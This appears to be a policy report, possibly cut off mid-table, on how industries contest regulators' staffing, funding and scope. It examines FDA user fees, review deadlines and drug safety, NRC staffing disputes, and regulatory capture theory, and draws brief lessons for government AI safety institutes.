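# How regulated industries contest the staffing and scope of technical regulators, and what AI safety institutes can expect

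## What technical regulators do and how they can be weakened

A technical regulator is a public body whose decisions depend on specialist staff who can test, inspect or review a technology or a firm. Such bodies regulate aircraft, medicines, power stations and banks. Their decisions cost companies money, and companies have long argued over how many people they should employ, who should pay for them and what they may oversee. Some of those arguments are self-serving, but in other cases the regulator is slow, wrong or exceeding its legal authority.

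Most of the history in this report comes from four American agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and inspects them for as long as they run. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs can be sold and inspects the factories that make them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the stock and bond markets, largely by making companies disclose their finances and by suing those that mislead investors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, writes and enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending.

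AI safety institutes are newer and have much less power. They are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop testing methods, but they cannot set binding standards and usually cannot license or block a model. The British AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff and priority access to top models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not learn how companies train those models. Its American counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same article draws a comparison with car safety, where government engineers run the crash tests, publish the results and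 then set the standards that manufacturers must meet.

### Capacity and scope

A regulator's scope is the products, firms and activities it has legal authority over. Its capacity is the staff, skills, money and access it has, measured against the work it must do. To see why the workload matters, suppose an agency employs 100 full-time equivalent (FTE) inspectors, where one FTE is one person's full working year. Each inspector completes ten inspections a year, and the law requires 1,000.

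| Situation | Inspectors (FTE) | Inspections each completes | Inspections the law requires | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100% |
| A fifth of the staff leave | 80 | 10 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Congress adds new sites | 100 | 10 | 1,250 | 80% |
| Lawsuits and paperwork take a fifth of everyone's time | 100 | 8 | 1,000 | 80% |
| All of these together | 80 | 8 | 1,250 | 51% |

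Only the departures reduce the headcount. A legislator who votes for the new sites, or a company that files the lawsuits, can truthfully say that nobody lost a job. Cutting scope makes the agency look better staffed. If Congress took half the sites off the original list, 50 inspectors would be enough, and the agency would look fully staffed while nobody inspected half the industry. So a staffing figure means little unless it is compared with what the staff are supposed to cover.

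The arithmetic also leaves out skill and access. An AI safety institute could double its staff and still know very little about a model if the developer will not explain how the model was trained.

Firms want different things from a regulator's review work and its oversight work. Review means deciding on applications that a firm needs approved before it can sell or build. Oversight is the inspection, surveillance, enforcement and research that continue after approval. A company with a pending application loses money every week it waits, so it has a reason to want more reviewers. Drug companies, for example, have paid fees for faster FDA review since 1992. Companies have no such reason to want more inspectors, so the same company can consistently ask for a larger review staff and a smaller oversight staff in the same year.

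### Who pays, and who can cut

Congress ordinarily funds American agencies through annual appropriations from general revenue. Members can cut an agency's budget by voting a smaller sum, without repealing any law or finding that the agency did anything wrong. The Atlanta Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, points out that the process also gives them some control over how an agency divides its money. A committee can keep the total the same while sharply cutting one division's share. CAISSI's $10 million could be cut in the same way.

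A user fee is a charge on regulated firms that pays for the regulator's work. Whether fees free an agency from the legislature depends on who sets the amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission collects fees, yet Congress still fixes its budget each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2017). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, may likewise collect only the total that Congress specifies. The main bank regulators set their own budgets and cover them with fees, assessments and investment income, so Congress can cut those budgets only by changing the law.

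Banks can also put pressure on a regulator by leaving its jurisdiction. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes banks that choose their markets or legal form so that the least rigorous regulator supervises them. When a bank leaves an agency funded by bank fees, the agency loses that income.

More unusually, the CFPB draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its requests grew from $161 million in fiscal year 2011 to $729 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Supreme Court upheld this funding in 2024, but Congress can still change it by statute, and a director who wants a smaller bureau can request less money.

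### Weakening an agency without touching its rules

In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) distinguish two kinds of deregulation. Substantive deregulation repeals or loosens particular rules or policies. Structural deregulation weakens an agency's ability to do its job while leaving its legal mandate in place. Their examples of the structural kind include leaving posts empty, leaving the agency without a permanent head, sidelining its experts, moving its resources elsewhere, burdening it with busywork and damaging its reputation. They trace the practice back to Richard Nixon, who withheld money that Congress had appropriated, and Ronald Reagan, whose administration deliberately understaffed agencies. They regard the first Trump administration as the most extreme recent case, but add that a president of any party could use the same tools.

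To loosen a pollution limit, a president usually needs the agency to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, and opponents can ask a court to throw the result out. A successor can restore the old limit through the same steps. A president who leaves the pollution inspectors' jobs vacant faces almost none of these requirements or legal challenges.

Freeman and Jacobs find each possible legal objection weak. The usual basis for suing a federal agency is the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under that law. The Act also exempts agency management and personnel matters from its rulemaking requirements, and rules about an agency's organization from public notice and comment. The Constitution obliges the president to execute the laws faithfully, but it is unclear whether a court would order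 any remedy for a breach. More specific statutes protect civil servants, limit acting appointments and restrict the withholding of appropriated money, but presidents have found ways around all of them. The damage also tends to happen in small steps that each look minor. Freeman and Jacobs conclude that only Congress can stop a president determined to weaken agencies, and they are not optimistic that it will.

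Their definition does not cover every budget dispute. It excludes ordinary swings in policy and enforcement priorities between administrations, though they accept that an extreme campaign against an agency's rules could have the same effect as an attack on its capacity.

That article is about presidents, whose powers differ from those of companies. A company cannot fire an inspector or leave a director's post vacant. It has to persuade a legislator or official who can, or use the tools open to any outsider, such as suing, filing comments, commissioning a study, declining to volunteer data or hiring away the agency's best people. The constitutional complaint mostly does not apply to companies, because they never swore to execute the laws and the First Amendment protects their right to petition for a smaller regulator. Industry pressure is easier to document than a vacancy, which may leave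 no written record. Lawsuits produce dockets, testimony produces transcripts, and federal law requires paid lobbyists to report their clients and the issues they worked on. It is difficult to show that this pressure caused a cut, because the politician who made the cut may have wanted it anyway.

### Why firms contest regulators

The best-known theory about industry and regulation holds that firms want to be regulated. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A rule that raises prices slightly costs each consumer too little to be worth studying, but it may be worth millions to each producer, so producers learn the details and organize. Stigler thought they most want control over who may enter the market. They prefer this to a cash subsidy, which would attract newcomers who would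 have to share it. He noted that the federal airline regulator had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

He also tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where highways were good, and where railroads carried freight over long distances, which trucks could not yet do well. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. It has still become the standard name for his idea, the steering of regulation toward the industry's interest and away from the public's.

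If Stigler were entirely right, established firms would defend their regulators, and sometimes they do. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the commission calmed the public while supervising very little, and that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it."

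Yet firms have also fought many regulators from the start. The economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1976 extended Stigler's theory to cover several competing interest groups, discussed this in an essay collected in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022). He argued that industry often resists a new regulator, as it did in the Progressive Era, the New Deal and the 1970s, but learns to work with it once it exists and plays a large part in what it does. Firms tend to defend the status quo, whatever it is.

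In 1971 Peltzman sat on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and rail. The truckers and their union lobbied against the plan, while the railroads and shippers, who stood to gain, did not lobby for it. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader of the House, told the committee that most members had some truckers and a union local in their districts, and the plan died. As president a few years later, with inflation high and a bankrupt railroad costing the treasury billions, Ford made the same reform a priority. Congress enacted all of it, transport prices fell and the railroads recovered. In this case the regulated truckers wanted to keep the regulator, and reducing its control turned out to be good policy.

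Carpenter and Moss's theory fits a fight over staff and scope more closely. They argue that capture can reduce regulation as easily as increase it. In what they call corrosive capture, organized firms make the rules or their enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. The methods include campaign contributions, pressure on politicians, the prospect of a job in the industry and threats of political or legal retaliation. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common than the kind Stigler described. One reason is that health, safety and environmental agencies regulate many industries at once. A barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others, whereas nearly every firm can agree on lower compliance costs.

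Moss and Carpenter also argue that capture alone doesn't justify abolishing a regulation. Abolition makes sense only if the regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss from capture, fall below the smallest net benefit that makes it worth having. With benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a threshold of 10, a regulation could lose up to 30 to industry influence and still be worth keeping. They suspect that most captured regulations are still worth keeping.

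All of this assumes that the firms are in the wrong, but regulators may overreach and firms may have good reason to complain. Stigler himself cited a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within one state, because of the expense and delay of federal reviews. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts Peltzman's related point that large firms can absorb the cost of the FDA's demand for proof that drugs are safe and effective, and of the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, while small firms struggle or leave. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *The Proper Role of Rules in a Gloriously Unruly Economy*, an advocacy paper from a project of the conservative Federalist Society, calls for better justification of rules and more checks on the people who write them. The paper also says that large, established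 groups have much better access to regulators than anyone else. That is a reason to give a small firm's complaint more weight than a large one's.

The remedy a firm asks for often helps to tell the two explanations apart. A firm whose real grievance is slow review would probably support paying for more reviewers, or name the rule that causes the delay and ask for its repeal. A firm that complains of slow review but asks Congress to cut the agency's staff needs to explain why. It may have a reason, such as that the agency wastes the staff it has, and that claim can be checked.

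### When to call something an industry campaign

Almost any decision by a regulator benefits some firm, so the benefit alone is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone alleges capture: an account of the public interest that could turn out to be false, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and evidence that the industry acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. Even Olney's letter doesn't meet this standard, because it shows only what one lawyer expected the commission to do.

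The evidence for capture also looks weaker on close examination in several other well-known cases. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that existing broadcasters put improper pressure on US radio regulators, who refused to open more of the spectrum in 1927, though historians had long attributed the refusal to the broadcasters' quiet influence. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Christopher Carrigan found industry influence at the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator that became a byword for capture after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but he also found voters and legislators who favored drilling and had given the agency conflicting jobs. AI is plainly a very complex field, and Nolan McCarty showed that a regulator in such a field may seem to favor industry while honestly pursuing the public interest, simply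 because it needs information that only the companies have.

A sensible test for an industry campaign requires action and intent, as the test for capture does. A change to a regulator's staff, money or scope counts as the work of industry when testimony, lawsuits, lobbying records or industry-funded studies show that companies or their associations sought it. It is not enough that the change suits them. Unlike a charge of capture, the test does not require that the public lost out, so a campaign can meet it and still be right on the merits, as the economists who campaigned against the trucking rules were. The test will miss some campaigns, because a private conversation between a chief executive and a senator usually leaves no record. Carpenter and Moss concede that their own standard may likewise lead them to under-diagnose capture.

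Critics told the Associated Press in November 2026 that closer White House control might mute CAISI's findings in deference to technology companies. Muted findings would certainly suit some of those companies, but the only company action the ABC News article reports is OpenAI's request that policymakers give the center more money and support.

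## Reviewers and inspectors: why drug companies pay for faster review

Drug companies complained for about twenty years that the FDA was too slow, then agreed to pay the agency to hire more people. Most of the money goes to review and much less to oversight, because review is worth more to the companies.

For a drug that will sell $500 million a year, approval one month earlier adds about $42 million in sales. According to the FDA, fees and appropriations together supported 5,153 full-time equivalents in drug review in fiscal 2025, and the agency spent $1.36 billion in fees on the work. If fees covered about three-quarters of the cost, as they did in 2023, the program cost about $1.8 billion, or roughly $350,000 per full-time equivalent including overheads. One month of the drug's sales would cover the cost of almost 120 full-time staff for a year.

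The $42 million is revenue, and the company might have earned some of it later anyway, because patent law restores part of the time lost to testing and review. It is still far more than the staff cost. If the FDA hires one more person to read reports of side effects in patients already taking the drug, the best outcome for the company is that the new monitor finds no problem, and the worst is that it has to add a warning to the label or stop selling the drug. All drug companies benefit a little when doctors trust the FDA to catch dangerous drugs, but that trust extends to their rivals' products too, so no single firm has much reason to pay for it.

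Firms care whether their products have to wait for a regulator's work. Factory inspection usually counts as oversight, but the FDA also inspects factories before it approves a drug, and companies care a great deal about those visits. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, blames manufacturing and facility problems for many of the FDA's letters declining to approve an application. The Chamber endorses extra meetings with FDA staff before a company applies and after the inspection.

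### The drug lag and the 1992 law

In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. Reviews grew longer, and by the 1970s doctors and companies were complaining of a "drug lag", meaning that patients in Britain and elsewhere got new medicines years before Americans did. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) notes that critics in those decades mostly accused the FDA of taking too long over the drugs it approved, not of rejecting drugs. Figures from the Chamber of Commerce support the complaint. It says that in 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and that 70 percent of new medicines were first approved abroad.

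Cutting the FDA's budget would probably have made the delays worse, and companies eventually concluded that they should pay for more reviewers. The manufacturers' association had opposed fees when the Reagan administration proposed them in the 1980s, because Congress could have cut the FDA's appropriation by the same amount and left companies paying for the same slow reviews.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) addressed that objection. It required the fees to add to the appropriation rather than replace it, and it let the FDA spend them only on reviewing applications. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications by a set deadline. The listed fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996, according to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*

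After Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, some members and conservative think tanks wanted to go further and hand drug review to private bodies. A company could then have chosen its reviewer, as a bank can choose its regulator, and the reviewers would have competed for its business. Congress did not adopt the idea for drugs. The fees had already weakened the case for it, since reviews were getting much faster, by 50 percent according to Olson. The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 renewed the fees for five years and allowed private review only for some lower-risk medical devices. The review deadline for an ordinary new drug then fell from 12 months to ten.

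### How the fees work

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) describes the current system. Congress sets the total fees for the first year of each five-year period, $1.15 billion in fiscal 2023, and a formula that adjusts the total for inflation and workload. Companies pay a fee for each application and an annual fee for products already on the market. Because the law fixes the total, the FDA collects nothing extra when it approves a particular drug. A company owes the application fee whether or not its drug is approved. If the fees affect the agency's judgment, they therefore do so through the terms attached to them, not by rewarding approval.

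The FDA negotiates those terms with industry groups before each renewal and sets them out in a letter of performance goals, such as deciding 90 percent of applications on time. Congress has generally accepted their agreement unchanged. Members regard the renewal as a bill that must pass because the FDA depends so heavily on the money, and they often use it to make other changes to drug law.

Patient and consumer groups can take part through separate consultations and public comments, but they do not negotiate directly with the FDA as the companies do. In April 2026, at the sixth consultation on the current renewal, FDA staff gave consumer advocates an overview of the agreement the agency was already proposing (FDA, 2026). The advocates raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data.

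Under provisions of the law that officials call triggers, the FDA may collect and use the fees only if appropriated spending on review stays at or above an inflation-adjusted benchmark. This protects companies from paying for work that taxpayers used to fund and gives Congress a strong reason not to cut the review budget.

The rest of the agency has no such protection. Suppose an agency gets $100 million from Congress and must spend at least $40 million of it on review. If Congress cuts the total by 10 percent, to $90 million, review still gets its $40 million, but funding for inspection, enforcement and research falls from $60 million to $50 million, a cut of 17 percent.

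At first companies also kept their money out of oversight. Under the 1992 law, fees could pay only for work between the submission of a drug application and the FDA's decision on it. After the renewals of 1997, 2002 and 2007, fees can also pay for work with companies during early development and clinical trials, and for side-effect reporting systems and follow-up studies after approval. The 2007 renewal came three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx over heart attacks and strokes. Industry now uses the wider scope to promote the fees. BIO (2026), the trade association for biotechnology companies, says that they let the FDA hire safety specialists as well as reviewers.

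Congress later copied the model for other products. The Congressional Research Service gives the share of each program's cost that fees covered in its first year and in fiscal 2023:

| Fee program | First year | Share paid by fees in first year | Share paid by fees in fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name drugs | 1993 | 7% | 75% |
| Medical devices | 2003 | 11% | 44% |
| Generic drugs | 2013 | 45% | 77% |
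| Biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs) | 2013 | 0% | 73% |

The law requires fees to supplement appropriations, and they do, because the appropriation has stayed above its benchmark. But this minimum does not make the appropriation grow, and company fees have paid for nearly all the growth in funding.

### What made reviews faster

The Chamber of Commerce attributes today's review speed directly to the fee law. It contrasts an average of 29 months in 1992 with a median today of 12 months for standard drugs and eight months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatment. This slightly overstates the gain in speed, because a few very long reviews raise an average but barely change a median. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* compares averages and reports a drop from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, which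 is still a large improvement.

Some of it has other causes. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, finds that more than half of approved products used at least one special designation or expedited pathway. More than one in ten approvals since 1992 relied on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or other indirect measure used in place of a benefit patients would notice.

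Carpenter, Chernew and Smith's *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) used 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 to try to separate the effect of FDA staff numbers from the effect of who paid for the staff. Each additional 100 staff was associated with a review time 3.3 months shorter, and the amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than its source. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reports that average approval time would have stayed at around 24 months if staffing had stayed at its 1980 level, and that the benefit of extra staff was visible several years before PDUFA became law in 1992. The researchers found no further effect from the law itself.

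The rate of 3.3 months per hundred employees cannot hold at every level of staffing. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. At that rate, the growth would have cut the average review by nearly 45 months, more than the length of the average review in 1991. Either the gains shrank as the center grew or many of the new employees took on new work. The study also did not examine whether faster reviews were worse.

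Still, the result undercuts two popular claims, that industry money made the FDA hasty and that the fee system deserves the credit for faster review. Reviewers paid from taxes got faster too, so Congress could have bought the same speed with ordinary appropriations. It chose not to, and companies were willing to pay fees instead.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines came with the fees, and they may have done harm. No law obliges the FDA to meet them, and in 2008 the agency described them as guidelines. But it has promised to meet them for nine applications in ten, and a poor record would put the next fee agreement at risk. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this gives the agency a stronger incentive to meet deadlines than to avoid hurried decisions. A missed deadline is obvious at once and could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars, while the damage from a hurried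 decision may take years to appear and is hard to trace back to the hurry.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested the idea in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They reported that 14 percent of drugs approved close to the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A severe problem meant a withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

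The FDA correctly objected that the data contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted his team had omitted four or five black box warnings. He replied in a 151-page memo that the FDA had also missed a number of warnings, and he released his raw data. The corrected figures, for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, were 15 percent of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against about 11, so a handful of missing warnings was bound to affect the ratio, which fell from nearly five to about three after the correction.

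In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of co-authors published a larger study in two parts. They first tested whether the deadlines changed when the FDA decided, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that a drug still under review would win approval, controlling for staff numbers. After 1992, a priority drug was about eight times more likely to win approval in its sixth month, when the deadline fell, than in its fourth. By the eighth month the chance had dropped almost twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak came at 12 months under the first fee law and moved to ten months when the deadline did, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

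The second part covered 337 drugs approved after 1992 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These estimates are very imprecise. Based on the standard errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and from about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

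Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve easy drugs early and argue over troublesome ones until the deadline, in which case drugs approved at the deadline would be riskier, but not because of the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching drugs on observable characteristics and by comparing deadline approvals with approvals at the same stage of review before 1992. They still found the link, but concede that a study of this kind cannot rule out hidden differences between the drugs.

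They also offer some evidence of how haste might do harm. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, the panel of outside experts that the FDA consults on difficult applications. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff described a rush at the end of the process to finish the labels, which tell doctors about a drug's dangers.

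FDA economists were unpersuaded. Clark Nardinelli, who had written the agency's 2008 reply, co-wrote *Time Enough for Safety* with Schick and Lanthier. They found clear errors in the 2012 data and said that it left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding those variables, they reported that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant." The FDA had a stake in that answer, but it had also been right about the errors in 2008.

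More recent work looks at deadlines that no company negotiated. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in those surges had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. This makes it more likely that rushing causes harm. It also suggests that regulators would still rush if the deadlines in the FDA's fee agreements were abolished.

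Taken together, the studies leave little doubt that deadlines cause approvals to bunch together. Deadlines probably also make some decisions worse, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. Wolfe (2014), of the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote in the medical journal BMJ that the industry's fees seem to have affected approvals. He attributed this influence to the changes in law, regulation and attitude that came with each renewal, as well as to the money.

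### Whether the speed was worth it

Even if faster review reduced safety, it was not necessarily a mistake, because patients also suffer while they wait for a good drug. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times*, by Berndt, Philipson and colleagues, notes that people had long accused the FDA of being too slow or too fast but had very little evidence about the trade-off between speed and safety.

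Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and two co-authors later compared the benefits and harms of faster review in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008). They valued what patients and producers gained from earlier access under the fee laws and converted the total into life-years, for a gain of at least 140,000. To estimate the harm, they counted the drugs that companies submitted under the first two fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons, which gave an extreme upper limit of about 56,000 life-years lost. The estimated gain was therefore at least two and a half times the loss, even on assumptions unfavorable to faster review.

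But their count of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, and the gain depends on converting money into years of life. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Their 2012 paper links each safety withdrawal to nearly 30,000 additional reports of deaths in the FDA's database of side effects, but they warn that doctors report only a fraction of cases and that a report does not prove the drug caused the death.

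The two camps disagree less than it seems. Philipson's group asks whether faster review was better than slow review, while Carpenter's asks whether the FDA could have achieved the same speed with less risk. The 2008 deadline study, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, proposed "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". That is a reasonable conclusion to draw from the 2003 result, which attributed faster review to staffing. The proposal is politically difficult because companies agreed to pay in return for deadlines, and it is not obvious that they would pay as much for reviewers who had none. Reactor developers, who also pay for their reviews, want deadlines from the NRC for the same reason.

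### The 2025 layoffs

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the FDA's staff as part of wider cuts at its parent department, Health and Human Services. World Pharma Today puts the loss at 3,500 positions, almost 20 percent of the agency. The department said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors. News reports soon described the loss of people both groups relied on, including staff who booked inspectors' travel and policy specialists who advised reviewers.

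The administration made the cuts, and the drug industry publicly opposed them. When Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine official, resigned under pressure the same week, BIO's chief executive, John Crowley, said he feared that losing experienced leaders would erode scientific standards. *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, warned that the FDA would have to return the fees it had collected if funding fell below the benchmark.

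The layoffs exposed a gap in the protection that fees provide. In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees, about $100 million more than it spent, and carried $414 million forward, enough for more than three months. The drug review program therefore lost staff in a year when it was not short of fee money. The triggers stop Congress from cutting the review budget while companies go on paying, but they do not stop an administration from dismissing the staff that budget supports or declining to replace them.

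The triggers also put pressure on the FDA's other work. That August, Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that FDA employees were concerned about the House's spending bill for fiscal 2026. The bill gave the agency enough money in total to satisfy the law, but the FDA might still have to cut work outside the fee programs to reach the minimum it must spend on review, like the $90 million agency in the earlier example. Companies wanted the rule as a guarantee for review, but when budgets are tight it can also lead to cuts in oversight, even if no company asks for them.

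### The renewal due in 2027

The current fee law expires on September 30, 2027. In August 2026, the FDA published a draft of the next agreement, PDUFA VIII, which covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The health department must send Congress a final version by January 15, 2027. BIO and the Chamber of Commerce both want Congress to pass it on time. After the November midterm elections, an FDA official said the results would probably not affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

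The draft would make the program cheaper. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports a net cut of about $48 million in base revenue, from $56 million in administrative savings less about $8 million for new positions. The draft would also end a fee adjustment for hiring and retention, limit another that tracks workload, and shrink the reserve the FDA may hold, but it would set aside money to bring staffing back to its fiscal 2025 level. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first deal in thirty years to get shorter and cheaper and to involve less hiring.

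The agreement does not mean that companies have turned against review staff. They negotiated it with an administration that had just cut the FDA, so it does not prove that they asked for the savings. But they did accept a plan whose staffing target would mostly restore lost staff, and which includes things they have wanted for years, such as an outside assessment of why so many applications fail on the first attempt.

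The draft PDUFA VIII commitment letter would let the FDA extend a drug's goal date once, at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If the FDA uses the extension for difficult drugs, reviewers will have an alternative to approving or rejecting on the last day. The draft would also keep some fee money going to drug safety monitoring, so companies would continue to pay for part of the oversight that the 1992 law excluded.

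That part is small compared with what appropriations have to cover. The FDA also regulates food, cosmetics and animal feed, and has to police products whose makers have nothing pending and so no reason to want a larger staff. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) shows the result, with fee revenue growing by more than 30 percent over several years while appropriations grew by about 2 percent, far less than prices did. The agency's total budget rose from $6.05 billion to $7.07 billion over the same period.

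## The claim that the regulator is too expensive and too slow: nuclear power

Reactor owners, unlike drug companies, pay for their own inspectors. Since 1990 Congress has required the NRC to collect nearly all of its budget in fees from the companies it licenses, so the fees cover inspection, enforcement and safety research as well as reviews. A utility with no application pending would pay less if the agency employed fewer people, and utilities have argued for decades that it employs too many. Companies that want to build new reactors complain more about delay.

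The combined case against the NRC has three premises:

1. American reactors have become much safer.
2. The NRC employs more people per reactor than regulators in other countries where reactors are about as safe.
3. Its reviews take so long that they delay or prevent plants the country needs.

People who make this claim conclude that the NRC could shrink or work faster without reducing safety. But a slow agency usually needs more staff, as the FDA did, so the NRC could become both smaller and faster only if its staff were wasting time or doing unnecessary work.

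### The proposal of 1998

In June 1998 a Senate appropriations subcommittee drafted a budget that would have cut more than 700 of the NRC's 2,934 staff, including more than 500 who oversaw power reactors. In the NRC's *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), Shirley Ann Jackson objected that the agency would lose nearly 40 percent of the people responsible for reactor safety.

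A consultants' study known as the Martin Report gave a similar figure, concluding that about 700 posts could be cut. The consultants had looked for managers who supervised only one person and for branches that duplicated each other's work. Joe Colvin, president of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, described the study to a different Senate committee on July 30 (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight*, 1999).

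Colvin asked the senators to authorize the NRC's budget one year at a time, instead of the committee's usual five, until they were satisfied with its reforms. He also wanted regular reports to Congress and an independent review of the agency, but he did not ask the senators to cut 700 posts. Annual authorization would have made the NRC defend its progress every year to senators who were already impatient with it.

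The industry is on record as seeking the short budgets and the outside review, but the evidence that it sought the staff cut is weaker. Jackson thought that some of the subcommittee's complaints were "longstanding nuclear power industry issues", which suggests influence but doesn't show who chose the size of the cut. The subcommittee's chairman, Pete Domenici, was himself an enthusiast for nuclear power. He later wrote in *A Brighter Tomorrow* (2004) that he had used the threat of deep cuts to make the agency change.

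### Safety, foreign regulators and delay

James Rhodes ran the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities set up to raise their own standards after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He told the senators that the industry's combined score on ten performance indicators had risen from 43 to 86 out of 100 between 1985 and 1997. Over the same years, by the NRC's own count, significant safety events fell by a factor of 20.

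Nobody at the hearing disputed the trend, but David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC, said it was only part of the evidence. Nine reactors were in long shutdowns because their owners had lost track of how their emergency equipment was supposed to work. The owners of the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan had just reported that one of its safety systems would not have worked at any time in the previous 13 years. At Haddam Neck in Connecticut, the pipes for some safety systems had been too small for all 28 years of the plant's operation. Faults like these don't show up in a count of events until the system is needed and fails.

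The two sides also disagreed about who deserved credit for the industry's improvement. In *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*, an NEI press release published by Newswise in 1998, Colvin said the industry had improved "despite, not because of" the way the NRC regulated it. Lochbaum credited some of the gains to NRC initiatives, such as a rule on maintenance. The decline in events is consistent with both explanations. The best evidence for Colvin's side is that the NRC had already cut average inspection hours per plant from 3,100 to 2,500 over four years, and neither side claimed that plants had become more dangerous as a result.

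The foreign comparison held up less well. Senator Wayne Allard said the Martin Report had found that France and Japan did the same job with half as many employees, and that matching them could save $90 million. Senator Jeff Sessions added that Britain had 5.7 inspectors per plant and the United States 14.5. Jackson replied that the French and Japanese figures left out the government technical organizations that did much of the regulators' analysis, and the research bodies as well. She listed other differences with France:

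| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies operating reactors | One national utility | More than 40 |
| Reactor designs | 3 | About 80 |
| Inspectors based at each plant | None | At least two |

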